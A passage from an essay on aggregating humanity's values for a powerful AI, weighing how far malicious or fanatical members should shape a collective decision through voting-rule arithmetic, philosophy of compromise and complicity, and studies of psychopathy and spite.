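| Each heir spends his own portion freely | 0.89 | −0.10 | −4.61 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| Two-party Nash bargain from a random-dictator baseline | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Sum of utilities scaled to equal variance | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the decision rule, a bad agent with one per cent of the influence can do the others no harm, or ten times as much harm as the estate could have done them good. How much the size of the share matters also depends on the rule, and under two of these rules it makes no difference.

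The best rule also depends on the share of malicious heirs. Majority voting is the best of the five when one heir in a hundred is malicious, but it is among the worst when 51 are. Under unanimity, a single malicious heir can waste the entire estate, yet no other rule here does better against a malicious majority. A group that doesn't know how many of its members are malicious therefore can't choose a rule just because it works best against one per cent.

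### The one-third threshold

A well-known problem in computer science has a sharp threshold for the size of the bad share. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagine generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, but there are traitors among them who may send different messages to different people. The generals represent parts of a computer system, and the traitors are faulty parts that send conflicting information.

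If nobody can sign their messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of all the generals are traitors. Suppose there are three, a commander and two lieutenants. The first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. He has to obey the order he received, in case the commander is loyal, and so does the second lieutenant. A traitorous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

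A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, and each then follows the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant lies, the two true reports form a majority. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same set of reports, so they make the same choice. In general, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to cope with *m* traitors. A hundred heirs could therefore reach agreement despite 33 liars, and a single malicious heir could not prevent it.

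Even this threshold depends on whether messages can be forged. If the generals can sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants find out when they compare them.

The theorem guarantees that the loyal generals will agree, but not that their plan will be good. Lamport and colleagues also want to prevent a few traitors from getting the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan, but they don't try to define a bad plan. They suggest a majority vote and argue that traitors can affect the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option could be called bad. This argument is reasonable for generals who all want to win and disagree only because they have seen different parts of the battlefield, but not for heirs who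 are divided 50 to 49 over whether to torment somebody.

A traitor in this model is someone who departs from the agreed procedure. A malicious heir who tells everyone the same thing and votes for what he really wants counts as loyal. Cederborg's fanatics don't need to lie or break any rule of the parliament, so no limit on the number of traitors would stop them from getting what they want.

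## The view that including a bad agent is wrong whatever the outcome

Suppose the malicious heir offers the others a deal in which he gives his million to the hospital if the estate's steward beats the gardener once a year. If a million dollars does one unit of good at the hospital and the beatings do half a unit of harm, the total with the deal is 99.5. Without the deal, he would spend the million on himself and the total would be 99.

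Anyone who judges the offer only by its total should accept it. Many people would refuse, even if he offered to pay for a second hospital. They think it would be wrong to agree even though nothing would be lost, and some would add that the heirs had already done wrong by letting such a man negotiate.

### Agreements that no benefit can justify

The philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, defines a "rotten compromise" as an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. By humiliation he means treating human beings as if they were not human. The victims usually have no part in the agreement. Margalit is thinking of states, but a plan for the whole human future would also be a political order, though the beating of one gardener hardly would be.

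He thinks people should often compromise, accepting some injustice for the sake of peace. He singles out cruelty and humiliation because he believes morality concerns what people owe one another as human beings. A regime that treats some people as less than human therefore attacks the basis of morality, and a bigger hospital doesn't repair that damage.

Margalit's main test case is the Constitution of the United States. To form the union, its framers accepted slavery, allowed the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand back people who had escaped. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called the result "a covenant with death and an agreement with hell". Margalit thinks the union probably did more to undermine slavery than to maintain it, but he judges the framers by what they could expect in good faith at the time. Enough people already favoured abolition to make it a realistic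 option, so the framers couldn't plead that nobody then knew better. The compromise was rotten if the soundest judgment available then was that the union would help slavery survive.

A sincere hope that slavery would eventually end is not enough either. Margalit sets a limit of one generation, which he calls the "desert generation" test, after the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land. He holds that nobody may sacrifice people now alive for later generations. James Madison, one of the framers, defended the 1808 clause by pointing out that slave imports could have continued forever under the old arrangement. Margalit replies that this comparison ignores the time limit, and that twenty years was close to a generation, given slaves' life expectancy.

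The lectures give only a conditional verdict on the Constitution. Margalit (2009) is blunter in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a talk about the book that grew out of the lectures. He calls slavery a cockroach in the soup, which destroys an agreement's moral standing, rather than a fly in the ointment, which only spoils the agreement. Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise* takes this to mean that a single rotten clause ruins everything else in the agreement, much as one bad part can ruin a whole in Moore's account of organic unities.

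It is less clear how absolute the ban is. In the talk, Margalit says that people must avoid rotten compromises "come what may". In the lectures, he calls that phrase an overstatement and says that people should accept a rotten compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. No hospital can justify beating the gardener, but saving fifty gardeners from the same treatment might. His position is then close to a lexical view that puts preventing cruelty before every other good, so the outcome matters where cruelty is concerned. However, it isn't quite a rule to minimise cruelty. If the heirs could spare two gardeners by agreeing to the beating of one, they would prevent worse cruelty, but perhaps not the *much* worse cruelty that the exception requires.

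This exception doesn't cover the bargain with Cederborg's fanatics, in which the heretics accept a lesser punishment to escape a far worse one. The bargain prevents no cruelty, because parliamentary CEV never holds the lottery that its delegates fear. If they had refused the bargain, the fanatics would have lost the vote and nobody would have suffered. The delegates can say that they acted in good faith on what they believed, but the designers can't, because they gave the delegates a false belief.

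### Answering for what someone else does

The malicious heir asked for the gardener to be beaten, and the steward did it. The other ninety-nine heirs only voted for it. Each can excuse their vote by saying that, if 51 votes were enough, no single vote made a difference and the gardener would have suffered anyway.

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects this excuse. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of one of his talks, describes the two common assumptions behind it, which are that I am accountable for a harm only if what I did made a difference to it, and only if I could have controlled whether it happened. On these assumptions, a large group can do something terrible for which none of its members is accountable. Kutz holds instead that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, whether or not their part changed the result. Lawson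 (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, starts from the same principle and wants to expand it. He is concerned with wrongs like genocide, which seems to be more than a large number of separate murders.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, put more weight on causes. They want to distinguish complicity from other kinds of involvement in wrongdoing, and their 2017 summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise*, describes what lies on either side of it. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because they are "co-principals" who each bear full responsibility for it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of a bank robbery, in which the lookout and the getaway driver are robbers just as much as the people with guns. At the other extreme, someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past may have no causal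 connection with it, and so may not be complicit.

Complicity lies between these. It is a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. As Lepora and Goodin define it, the contributor must act voluntarily and must know, or be at fault for not knowing, that he is contributing to a wrong. He doesn't have to want the wrong to happen. So an heir who votes for the beating only to get a better hospital can't defend himself by saying he dislikes cruelty.

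If the ninety-nine vote for the beating and instruct the steward to carry it out, they are probably co-principals. If so, each bears the whole responsibility, not a ninety-ninth of it, even though the estate's losses can be divided among the heirs. The malicious heir's share of influence, *s*, doesn't change how responsible the others are, even if it is only a tenth of one per cent.

People who are merely complicit can be more or less to blame. Lepora and Goodin say the degree of blame depends on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for his own act, how much he contributes, and how far he shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Suppose one heir votes against the beating but leaves his money in the fund that pays the steward. He knows what the money pays for, so he is complicit, but he contributes little and doesn't share the purpose. A clerk who pays the steward's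 wages but has no way of knowing about the beatings isn't complicit.

The decision rule affects the size of a contribution. A contribution is "essential" if the wrong could not happen without it in any of the relevant alternatives. Suppose the malicious heir wants to do the beating himself and needs the others' permission. Under unanimity, each heir's consent is essential, because each could stop him by withholding it. Under majority rule, no single vote is essential unless the result is close. Unanimity therefore gives people the most protection against being outvoted, but it also makes it hardest for any of them to claim that they could not have prevented the wrong.

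None of this makes the ban absolute. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity is wrong in itself but may still be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, as when aid workers must deal with a militia to reach its victims. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) uses the word "dirty" for compromises that people ought to make despite the wrong they involve. Someone who takes this position might accept the beating in return for a large enough hospital, while admitting that he had wronged the gardener. Margalit would refuse unless accepting prevented much worse cruelty.

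### Whether evil differs in kind from ordinary wrongdoing

Most groups include people who lie or cheat, and hardly anyone thinks this makes it wrong to hold a vote. Someone who objects only to malicious members may believe that evil differs in kind from ordinary wrongdoing, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* describes several accounts of how evil differs from ordinary wrongdoing. Hillel Steiner argued in 2002 that an evil act is a wrong act that the person doing it enjoys. On his account, ordinary wrongs lack this pleasure entirely, so evil would differ from them in kind. But a killer who tortures his victims without enjoying it surely does evil, and a man who enjoys telling a white lie doesn't. Steiner's account would also classify a malicious agent by whether he enjoys the act, so a sadist who has the gardener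 beaten would be doing evil, but a fanatic who did the same from a grim sense of duty would not.

Luke Russell argued in 2007 that an evil act may simply be a very wrong one. Like Steiner, he assumes that two things differ in kind only if every instance of one has some property that no instance of the other has. Calder (2013), in *Is evil just very wrong?*, rejects this test as implausible. He thinks two concepts differ in kind if they don't share all their essential properties. On his account, an evildoer must intend his victim to suffer significant harm. Someone who cheats or drives recklessly can do wrong without intending any harm, so evil differs in kind from ordinary wrongdoing.

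Hallie Liberto and Fred Harrington (2016) propose that concepts can also differ in which of their shared elements determines their degree. Altruism and heroism both involve acting for others at some sacrifice to oneself. How altruistic an act is depends on how far it is done for others, while how heroic it is depends on the size of the sacrifice. Evil and wrongdoing might likewise share the same elements, with the amount of harm determining how evil an act is but not how wrong it is.

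Calder's account fits the distinction between malicious and indifferent agents quite well, since only the malicious agent aims at harm. The account gives some support to the idea that the two pose moral problems that differ in kind and not only in degree. Margalit makes a comparable distinction between regimes. According to a review in Commonweal, he considers compromise with Stalin more acceptable than compromise with Hitler, because Stalin's regime was cruel but didn't reject the idea of shared humanity in the same way.

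Even if Calder is right, his point concerns only the malicious heir's acts, not what the others do when they count his vote. Complicity is what connects his evil with their conduct. The case against the beating also doesn't depend on evil being special. If "evil" only means "very wrong", having the gardener beaten may still be wrong enough that no hospital could justify it.

The appeal to evil is also harder to apply to a man who never gets his way. The encyclopedia discusses a "sadistic voyeur", who enjoys watching suffering he did not cause. Some philosophers call this an evil act, while others say he has an evil character but has done nothing evil. An heir who votes for cruelty and always loses is in a similar position, so an objection to including him must rest largely on his character. Russell, in *Does evil exist and, if so, are some people just plain evil?*, says calling someone an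 evil person treats him as "a moral write-off", someone who could not become good. Russell thinks there are such people, but some philosophers doubt it.

The case for excluding psychopaths on this ground is particularly weak, because evil requires moral responsibility and philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths have it. Some think that nobody can really believe an act is wrong without feeling some reluctance to do it. They conclude that psychopaths, who feel no such reluctance, don't fully understand wrongness. Others think this understanding is purely intellectual and that psychopaths have as much of it as anyone. On the first view, a psychopath may be less responsible for what he does than a conscientious fanatic.

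### The wrong of leaving someone out

There is an equally serious objection to excluding the bad heir. The decision will bind all hundred heirs, and if the others give him no part in making it, they are treating him as an inferior. Even if they governed the estate well and left him richer, this would not answer his complaint, because on this view they owe him a part in the decision whatever the outcome. Yudkowsky's worry about disenfranchisement is partly of this kind.

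Margalit's own reasoning supports the complaint. He condemns rotten compromises because they deny that all people count simply because they are human, and the malicious heir is still human despite his cruelty.

The philosopher John Rawls faced a similar difficulty in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he asked how citizens who disagree deeply about how to live could share a just society. Some doctrines reject democratic freedoms altogether, and he wrote that society has the task of containing them "like war and disease". The comparison is about the doctrines, not the people who hold them. Pennanen, in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior*, points out that Rawls never explains exactly what containment involves. Rawls also thought that only a constitutional emergency could justify restricting political speech.

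Jonathan Quong develops the idea. For him, a reasonable citizen accepts three ideas and gives them priority over his other aims: society should be a fair system of cooperation for mutual benefit, citizens are free and equal, and free people will go on disagreeing about how to live. The malicious heir isn't reasonable in this sense because he doesn't regard the gardener as an equal. Nor is an indifferent heir who agrees with all three ideas but ignores them whenever they would cost him money.

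As Pennanen explains, Quong holds that unreasonable citizens keep the same rights and benefits as everybody else but lose their say in what counts as a fair justification. When the others work out which terms everyone could reasonably accept, they needn't look for terms that would satisfy a man who wants the gardener beaten. Quong adds that there is "no right to be unreasonable", so ordinary rights don't protect the pursuit of an unreasonable aim. Parents who choose an illiberal religious school have some reasonable interests, which the state has to weigh, but in his view Nazis who use free speech to attack the equality on which that right depends have no such claim.

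In the estate case, this would let the bad heir keep his property, his protection against assault, and presumably his vote. He could expect the others to take a request for a house seriously, but not to weigh his wish for the beating against the gardener's wish to avoid it.

Pennanen collects several objections. Matt Sleat accepts that people dividing a cake fairly may ignore someone who wants all of it, but he says this doesn't explain why they may force him to live with a division nobody has justified to him. Quong would answer that letting him take more would mean ignoring what justice requires. Anthony Laden worries more generally that people can have legal rights and even some social esteem and still lack fully equal respect, if others with more power decide what their relationship will be. On this view, keeping the bad heir's vote but dismissing part of what he says is already a form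 of inequality.

Martha Nussbaum worries that strict standards of reasonableness would count many decent people as unreasonable, including followers of major religions who respect their fellow citizens. Pennanen concludes that Quong's case for restricting people ultimately depends on how serious a threat they pose, despite its emphasis on reasonableness. If so, calling the heir unreasonable does not by itself give the others grounds to act against him.

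Equal standing, like the ban on rotten compromise, must have some exceptions. Few people would let a man keep his vote if it were certain to cause a massacre, and Rawls allows for emergencies. But if both principles have exceptions only in extreme cases, a group with a malicious member may seem bound to do wrong in ordinary cases, whether it includes him or leaves him out. It can avoid this as long as it can include him without doing what he wants.

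### The vote, the portion and the beating

In the first case, a malicious heir has a vote but loses every time. The others use the whole estate as they like, and the total is 100. Nobody beats the gardener, so the others have no wrong to contribute to. The badness of the wrong, the first factor in Lepora and Goodin's formula, is therefore zero.

Someone might still object that including him in the decision makes his wishes respectable. Margalit observes that a compromise can legitimise the other side's point of view, and that a government may find it harder to recognise an armed group as a negotiating partner than to make any concession to it. But the heirs haven't compromised with this man. By counting his vote and rejecting his proposal, they have recognised him as a member without granting that the proposal has any merit.

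A better objection is that he might one day cast the deciding vote. Lepora and Goodin count potential contributions toward complicity, so heirs who gave him a vote when they expected a close result on the beating could be complicit. But this objection depends on what is likely to happen, so it can't show that including him is wrong whatever the outcome. If he is sure to lose, excluding him would deny him equal standing without protecting anyone.

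The others could wrong him in a different way if, besides stopping the beating, they used their majority to take his million. His wish for a house is as reasonable as theirs. Equal standing may therefore be a reason to give him a private portion, even if he uses it so selfishly that the total falls from 100 to 99.

If he spends that portion on a house and a boat, the complicity argument is weak here too, because helping a bad man live comfortably doesn't wrong anybody. But the argument is weak only if his spending is harmless as well as private. If he hires someone to beat the gardener, and the others had good reason to expect it when they handed over the money, they have knowingly contributed. Deliberately not asking doesn't excuse them, since culpable ignorance is enough for complicity.

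A private world in which the bad agent torments people he has created is a harder case. If the others supply the resources and know what he will do, they are complicit. If the resources were already his and the others only look away, Lepora and Goodin might say that the others have contributed nothing, since some ways of overlooking a wrong have no effect on it. Margalit is stricter. He warns against agreeing "even passively" to a regime of cruelty and humiliation, and a treaty that guarantees every owner the right to do as he likes in his own world looks like such an agreement. On Margalit's view, that would make the treaty rotten however good the other worlds were.

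The complicity argument is strongest when the group carries out the malicious heir's cruelty for him. The total of 99.5 is higher than with the private portion, but the heirs have ordered the beating themselves. Kutz would hold each of them accountable even if no single vote was needed, and Lepora and Goodin would probably call them co-principals. The malicious heir can't answer this by appealing to his equal standing, because a right to take part in a decision isn't a right to have others do cruel things for him, and the gardener has a standing of his own. The heretics who convert and vote with the fanatics are in a similar position to the ninety-nine. Fear may partly excuse them, but they would be joining in the punishment of the other heretics.

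In all three cases the malicious heir has a seat, so the seat can't be what makes the beating wrong. The others could refuse the beating and let him stay. Throwing him out wouldn't be enough to keep them from doing wrong either, since ninety-nine ordinary heirs might have the gardener beaten to make him work harder. The argument from complicity rules out serving certain aims, and it rules out seating certain people only if the decision rule makes it impossible to seat them without serving those aims. The random-dictator baseline comes close to making it impossible, because under it the others concede some cruelty to a fanatic who has a seat. Anyone who knows this and adopts the rule anyway contributes to that cruelty.

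In Margalit's treatment of the Munich Agreement, by contrast, the person seems to be what matters. In 1938 Britain and France agreed that Hitler could take the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Margalit says that this compromise was rotten because of who signed it, not because of its terms. If Walther Rathenau had asked for the same land on behalf of the democratic Weimar Republic, citing the inhabitants' right to self-determination, his argument might have been flawed, but the agreement wouldn't have been rotten.

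But Margalit rules Hitler out because of Nazism's aim, which was to destroy the idea of shared humanity. As Philosophy Now adds, the land Hitler gained also strengthened a regime built on cruelty. Giving the malicious heir his million would raise the same objection if he could use it to hire a gang, however innocent the terms looked, but giving him a house and a boat doesn't raise it. The cases also differ in how the parties came to deal with each other. Chamberlain chose to make an agreement with Hitler about land that belonged to neither of them, whereas the heirs never chose the hundredth man, and refusing to deal with him at all would take away a place he already has.

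## How common lasting malice is, and whether reflection removes it

Every calculation with the hundred heirs has assumed a known number of malicious heirs, but nobody has measured the proportion in a real population. It depends on how many people want harm to others for its own sake, and on how many of them would still want it if they knew more and had thought for longer. Psychologists have estimated how common psychopathy is and asked people about cruelty and revenge, and economists have watched volunteers pay to destroy each other's money. There is much less evidence about what people would want after long reflection, and all of it is indirect.

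### Counting psychopaths

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. They estimate that 4.5 per cent of adults are psychopaths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 7.9 per cent. The rates in individual samples varied widely, from 0 to 21 per cent.

Some of the disagreement comes from how studies measure psychopathy. Researchers usually treat the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised as the best instrument. An assessor interviews the person, consults records, and scores 20 items for a total between 0 and 40, with 30 as the usual cut-off for psychopathy. The psychologist Robert Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and it includes items on juvenile delinquency and revoked parole. A man who has never been arrested scores low on those items, even if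 he cares little about other people. Studies that used the checklist or its short version give a combined rate of 1.2 per cent. The other studies, which mostly used self-report questionnaires, give 5.4 per cent.

*What is malevolence?* argues for using the combined estimate from all instruments, 4.5 per cent, because the people most likely to gain power are those who avoid convictions. It adds that even this figure may be too low, since people have reasons to hide such traits in a questionnaire.

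The choice of cut-off can also determine the rate almost by itself. Four of the questionnaire studies count anyone who scores far enough above the average of a reference group. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of people will score more than two standard deviations above the average, and about 6.7 per cent will score more than 1.5 above it, even if none of them are malicious.

The rate also depends on whom researchers test. It was 1.9 per cent in samples from the general community, 8.1 per cent among university students, and 12.9 per cent among employees of certain organisations. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed the type of sample and the instrument together, the sample still made a clear difference, while the effect of the instrument was just short of statistical significance. The figure for organisations is uncertain because it comes from only three studies with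 668 people. If it is roughly right, it matters a great deal, because *s* is a share of influence, not of people. Coherent extrapolated volition would count a manager once, like everyone else, but most real institutions give managers more weight.

A later study gives some reason to prefer the low figures. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions of psychopathy to 682 people and found low rates under all of them.

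The checklist and the questionnaires measure traits such as shallow feelings, manipulation and a lack of remorse. They suggest that perhaps one to five of the hundred heirs might not care about the others, but they don't show how many would pay to see the others suffer.

### What people admit to in surveys

*What is malevolence?* draws on a survey in which more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries rated 16 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements measure a general "dark factor" behind many unpleasant traits, but some of them correspond quite well to the differences between malicious agents, indifferent agents and threateners.

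| Response to the survey | Share of people | Nearest type of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them | 16.7% | Malicious |
| Would take a punch so that someone they dislike gets two | 21.1% | Malicious |
| Deny that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable | 11.8% | Indifferent |
| Deny that they find it hard to see someone suffer | 11.4% | Indifferent |
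| Strongly agree that it is wise to keep information to use against people later | 14.5% | Threatener |

Judging by these answers, about one person in six has malicious wishes, which makes such wishes more common than psychopathy. This is surprising, and there are reasons not to take it at face value. Agreeing with a statement has no consequences for the respondent, and some people may have been joking. *What is malevolence?* says that perhaps four per cent of respondents did not mean their answers, but that more people probably hide such wishes than invent them. The percentages have also not been adjusted to match each country's population.

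A bigger difficulty is that the survey's wording doesn't separate people who want a few others to suffer from Cederborg's fanatics, who think that nearly everybody deserves to suffer as much as possible. Someone who wants "some people" to suffer may be thinking of a war criminal, or of her former husband. Her wish is malicious in the sense used here, but she has no quarrel with the other ninety-eight heirs, and a fairly small punishment of one man might satisfy her. She may spend very little of her million on harm, so counting her as a full malicious heir in the earlier arithmetic would exaggerate the damage.

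Revenge is an example of a limited wish. In a 2021 German household survey, about 12 per cent of respondents said they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong. Most of them presumably don't want to hurt anyone who leaves them alone.

A stricter measure gives a lower number. On a website where anyone can take the dark-factor test, about three per cent of people score at least as high as someone who agrees with every dark statement and disagrees with every kind one. *What is malevolence?* describes such answers as worrying in anybody with real influence over a very powerful AI. But these people chose to take a test of dark traits, so they may not be typical. The score also combines cruelty with callousness and scheming, so the three per cent isn't an estimate of how many people are malicious.

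### Paying to destroy other people's money

Experiments avoid one weakness of surveys, because participants do something to each other instead of describing what they would like to do. For *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) brought 116 people, mostly students, to a laboratory at Warwick University. They sat behind screens in groups of four and won money by betting. Two players in each group also received extra money, only because of the alphabetical order of their surnames. Just before the final stage, those two had about 11 pounds each and the others had about six.

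Each player could then destroy some of the others' money, but not take it. Destroying a pound cost between 2 and 25 pence, depending on the session. Of the players, 62.5 per cent did destroy money, although economics textbooks predict that nobody will, and the average player lost nearly half of what he had. Raising the price from 2 to 10 pence made almost no difference, though people destroyed less at 25. By setting the price, the experimenters were in effect setting a harm ratio, since a pound spent on harm destroyed fifty pounds at the lowest price and four at the highest.

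Most of these people were probably not sadists. They took more from the richest players than from anyone else, and players who had received no gift cared whether the others had won their money by betting or been handed it. Players who had received a gift seem to have expected an attack and retaliated in advance. Because the computer raised any negative balance to zero, a player who expected to lose everything could destroy others' money for free. Zizzo and Oswald found little sign that this flaw affected the results, since players who destroyed money were no more likely to end up bankrupt than players who didn't.

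In Zizzo's follow-up, *Fear the Evil Eye*, every player made a decision, but the experimenter carried out only one, chosen at random. This is a very small random dictatorship. Almost half the players chose to destroy money, and they eliminated about 23 per cent of the others' earnings. Retaliating in advance makes little sense under this rule, because if your decision takes effect, nobody else's does. Envy and a sense of unfairness remain possible motives.

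In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove those motives as well. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements. The students worked in anonymous pairs, and both members could expect to earn the same. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's pay, which neither cost nor earned them any money.

In one version, the students could see exactly what their partners had done, and only 8.5 per cent of decisions destroyed any money. In the other, chance also destroyed some of each student's pay, so victims usually couldn't tell whether their partner was responsible, and 39.4 per cent of decisions destroyed money. In both versions, destruction rose sharply in the last round, when the victim could no longer retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the destruction to a pleasure in being nasty, which fear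 of retaliation normally holds back.

They admit there are other explanations. Some students may have wanted to finish ahead of their partners, and others may have expected nastiness and retaliated in advance. The 39.4 per cent is also a share of decisions, not of people, so we can't tell from it how many of the 40 were nasty. And because destruction was free, we can't tell how much anyone wanted it. A student who burns 80 cents for fun may not be willing to pay even one cent to do it, whereas a malicious heir would give something up to hurt the others.

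People are restrained by more than fear of retaliation. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann 2009) reports an experiment in which players could pay to destroy each other's money. Each pair met only once, so nobody had to fear later revenge. Players destroyed more when there was a chance that the money would disappear anyway, probably because they felt less responsible for the loss. If so, many people who will do a nasty thing under the right conditions are uneasy about it, which makes it more plausible that they would disown it on reflection.

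Other people harm those who have helped them. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group gained but the contributor lost. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could spend one token to take three away from another member. The groups played ten rounds.

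Students in different cities punished free riders about equally. They differed much more in how much they punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Students in Boston and Melbourne rarely punished such people, but students in Muscat and Athens often did. In some cities, students punished the most generous players as harshly as the free riders. Groups in the least cooperative city contributed 29 per cent of their tokens on average, compared with 90 per cent in the most cooperative one.

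Revenge explains part of this. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next, perhaps because they guessed that cooperators had punished them. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like dodging taxes. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* warns that such comparisons between societies are only correlations. Low cooperation might result from antisocial punishment rather than cause it. Still, the same game produces much more spite in some cities than in others, so spite probably doesn't come only from a fixed minority of cruel people.

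All of these experiments involve a few pounds or less. They show that a fair number of ordinary people will harm a stranger for no material gain, at least when the harm is small and the stranger can't find out who did it. They don't show that the same people would want him tortured, since players could only make him lose a little money. The experiments could also miss serious malice, because hatred usually has a particular target, such as a rival sect or a former friend. A man who would ruin himself to hurt his brother may have no interest in destroying 80 cents of a student's money.

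### Knowing that an act is wrong and not caring

If bad people did harm because they didn't understand that it was wrong, more knowledge might cure them. Psychopaths have long been thought to lack this understanding. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants in total, to test whether they do.

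The studies used two kinds of test. In one, people face a sacrificial dilemma, such as whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train from killing five people. In the other, they consider a problem such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and then rank the reasons by how much they matter. Moral reasoning scores on this second test range from low for people who think mostly about their own interests to high for those who appeal to general principles.

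Psychopathy correlated only weakly with unusual moral judgment (r = 0.14), accounting for about two per cent of the variation between people. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the true relation may be weaker still, although the difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

The dilemmas may not even measure a defect. Willingness to push the man off the bridge counts as unusual, but a utilitarian may think pushing him is right. In a separate analysis of six studies that asked people which considerations matter morally, those with more psychopathic traits gave somewhat less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17). Marshall and colleagues compare this to having different tastes and hesitate to call it a lack of understanding.

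They suggest that psychopaths may understand morality about as well as anyone, but not care enough to act on it. They also consider other explanations, including that hypothetical dilemmas about trains reveal little about how people behave in real life. The result counts against the idea that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong. It won't persuade philosophers who think that real moral understanding includes some reluctance to do wrong, because the tests record only people's answers and don't measure that reluctance.

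If this reading is right, reflection may do little to change the indifferent heir. He already knows that the tannery will poison the village, so he would learn nothing new from better evidence of it. But he has no wish to poison anyone and will still drop the plan for 70,000 dollars, so his continued indifference doesn't make the bargain any worse.

The studies provide very little evidence about malice, because none of the tests measured whether people enjoy others' suffering or think that somebody deserves it. A person can pass every test of moral reasoning and still hate his neighbours. A fanatic might do especially well, since he constantly appeals to general principles.

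### Whether malice survives reflection

Some people think that no one would still have fanatical wishes after careful reflection. On this view, anyone who wants heretics to suffer must be confused, misinformed, or too frightened or angry to think straight. If such people corrected these faults, they would lose the wish, and parliamentary CEV would have no fanatics to bargain with.

There is some evidence for this. *What is malevolence?* describes research in which even people with strong dark traits rated those traits as unlikeable on the whole, though less so than other people did. They resemble Fred, who hates Steve but hopes to stop. A procedure based on what they would want if they were more like the people they wish to be will tend to remove their malice.

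Hatred also depends heavily on factual beliefs. A man may want heretics to suffer because he thinks they know the truth and reject it out of wickedness. If he learned that they disagree because they grew up with different parents and books, he might no longer see anything to punish. Much of the spite in the laboratory was also a response to circumstances, such as undeserved gifts or an earlier punishment. Someone who is secure and well informed would meet fewer of these provocations.

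*The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) bears a little more directly on reflection. Participants played a public goods game with punishment while holding numbers in memory, and those with longer numbers to remember punished cooperators more often. If having less capacity to think makes people more spiteful, then more thought might make them less so. A distracted student is very different from a person who has reflected for a thousand years, but the result gives some reason to hope that reflection reduces malice.

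In the same experiment, though, the extra mental load did not change how much people punished free riders. Distraction apparently isn't what makes people punish somebody who seems to deserve it, so there is less reason to expect that thinking would stop them.

Retributivism is a problem for the claim about considered wishes. It is the view that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer, whether or not this deters others or protects the public. *What is malevolence?* notes that people can hold this view on purely intellectual grounds, and describes it as a reflective endorsement of vengeful feelings. Immanuel Kant had surely reflected on the question, whether or not he was right, and he thought that a society about to dissolve itself should first execute the last murderer in its prisons, even though there would be nobody left for the execution to protect.

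A defender of the optimistic view can answer that Kant was not a fanatic. He wanted the punishment to match the crime, and one execution is far milder than the torments Cederborg describes. A retributivist would endorse those torments only if he also believed that heresy is an infinitely serious crime and that almost everybody is guilty of it. Reflection might remove those extra beliefs and leave only the wish that murderers go to prison. This answer is probably right about most people who want somebody punished. An heir who wanted only to see murderers imprisoned would do little damage, even if he never stopped wanting it.

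Reflection may not remove everyone's support for extreme punishment. Some defenders of the doctrine of hell have argued that an offence against an infinitely great being deserves infinite punishment. On that premise, the most extreme torment is proportionate. The premise may be false, but learning more facts about the world wouldn't show that, and someone who accepts it doesn't have to be angry or confused. He may even regret what he thinks justice requires.

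*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives another reason to doubt that reflection will always work. It identifies fanatical ideologies by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. It attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 largely to such ideologies, among them the Taiping Rebellion and the regimes of Stalin, Mao and Hitler. Certainty matters most here, because a person who regards doubt as a sin has a reason not to reflect at all. Althaus warns that in future conflicts over values, fanatical disagreements may be locked in, leaving no room for change, trade or compromise.

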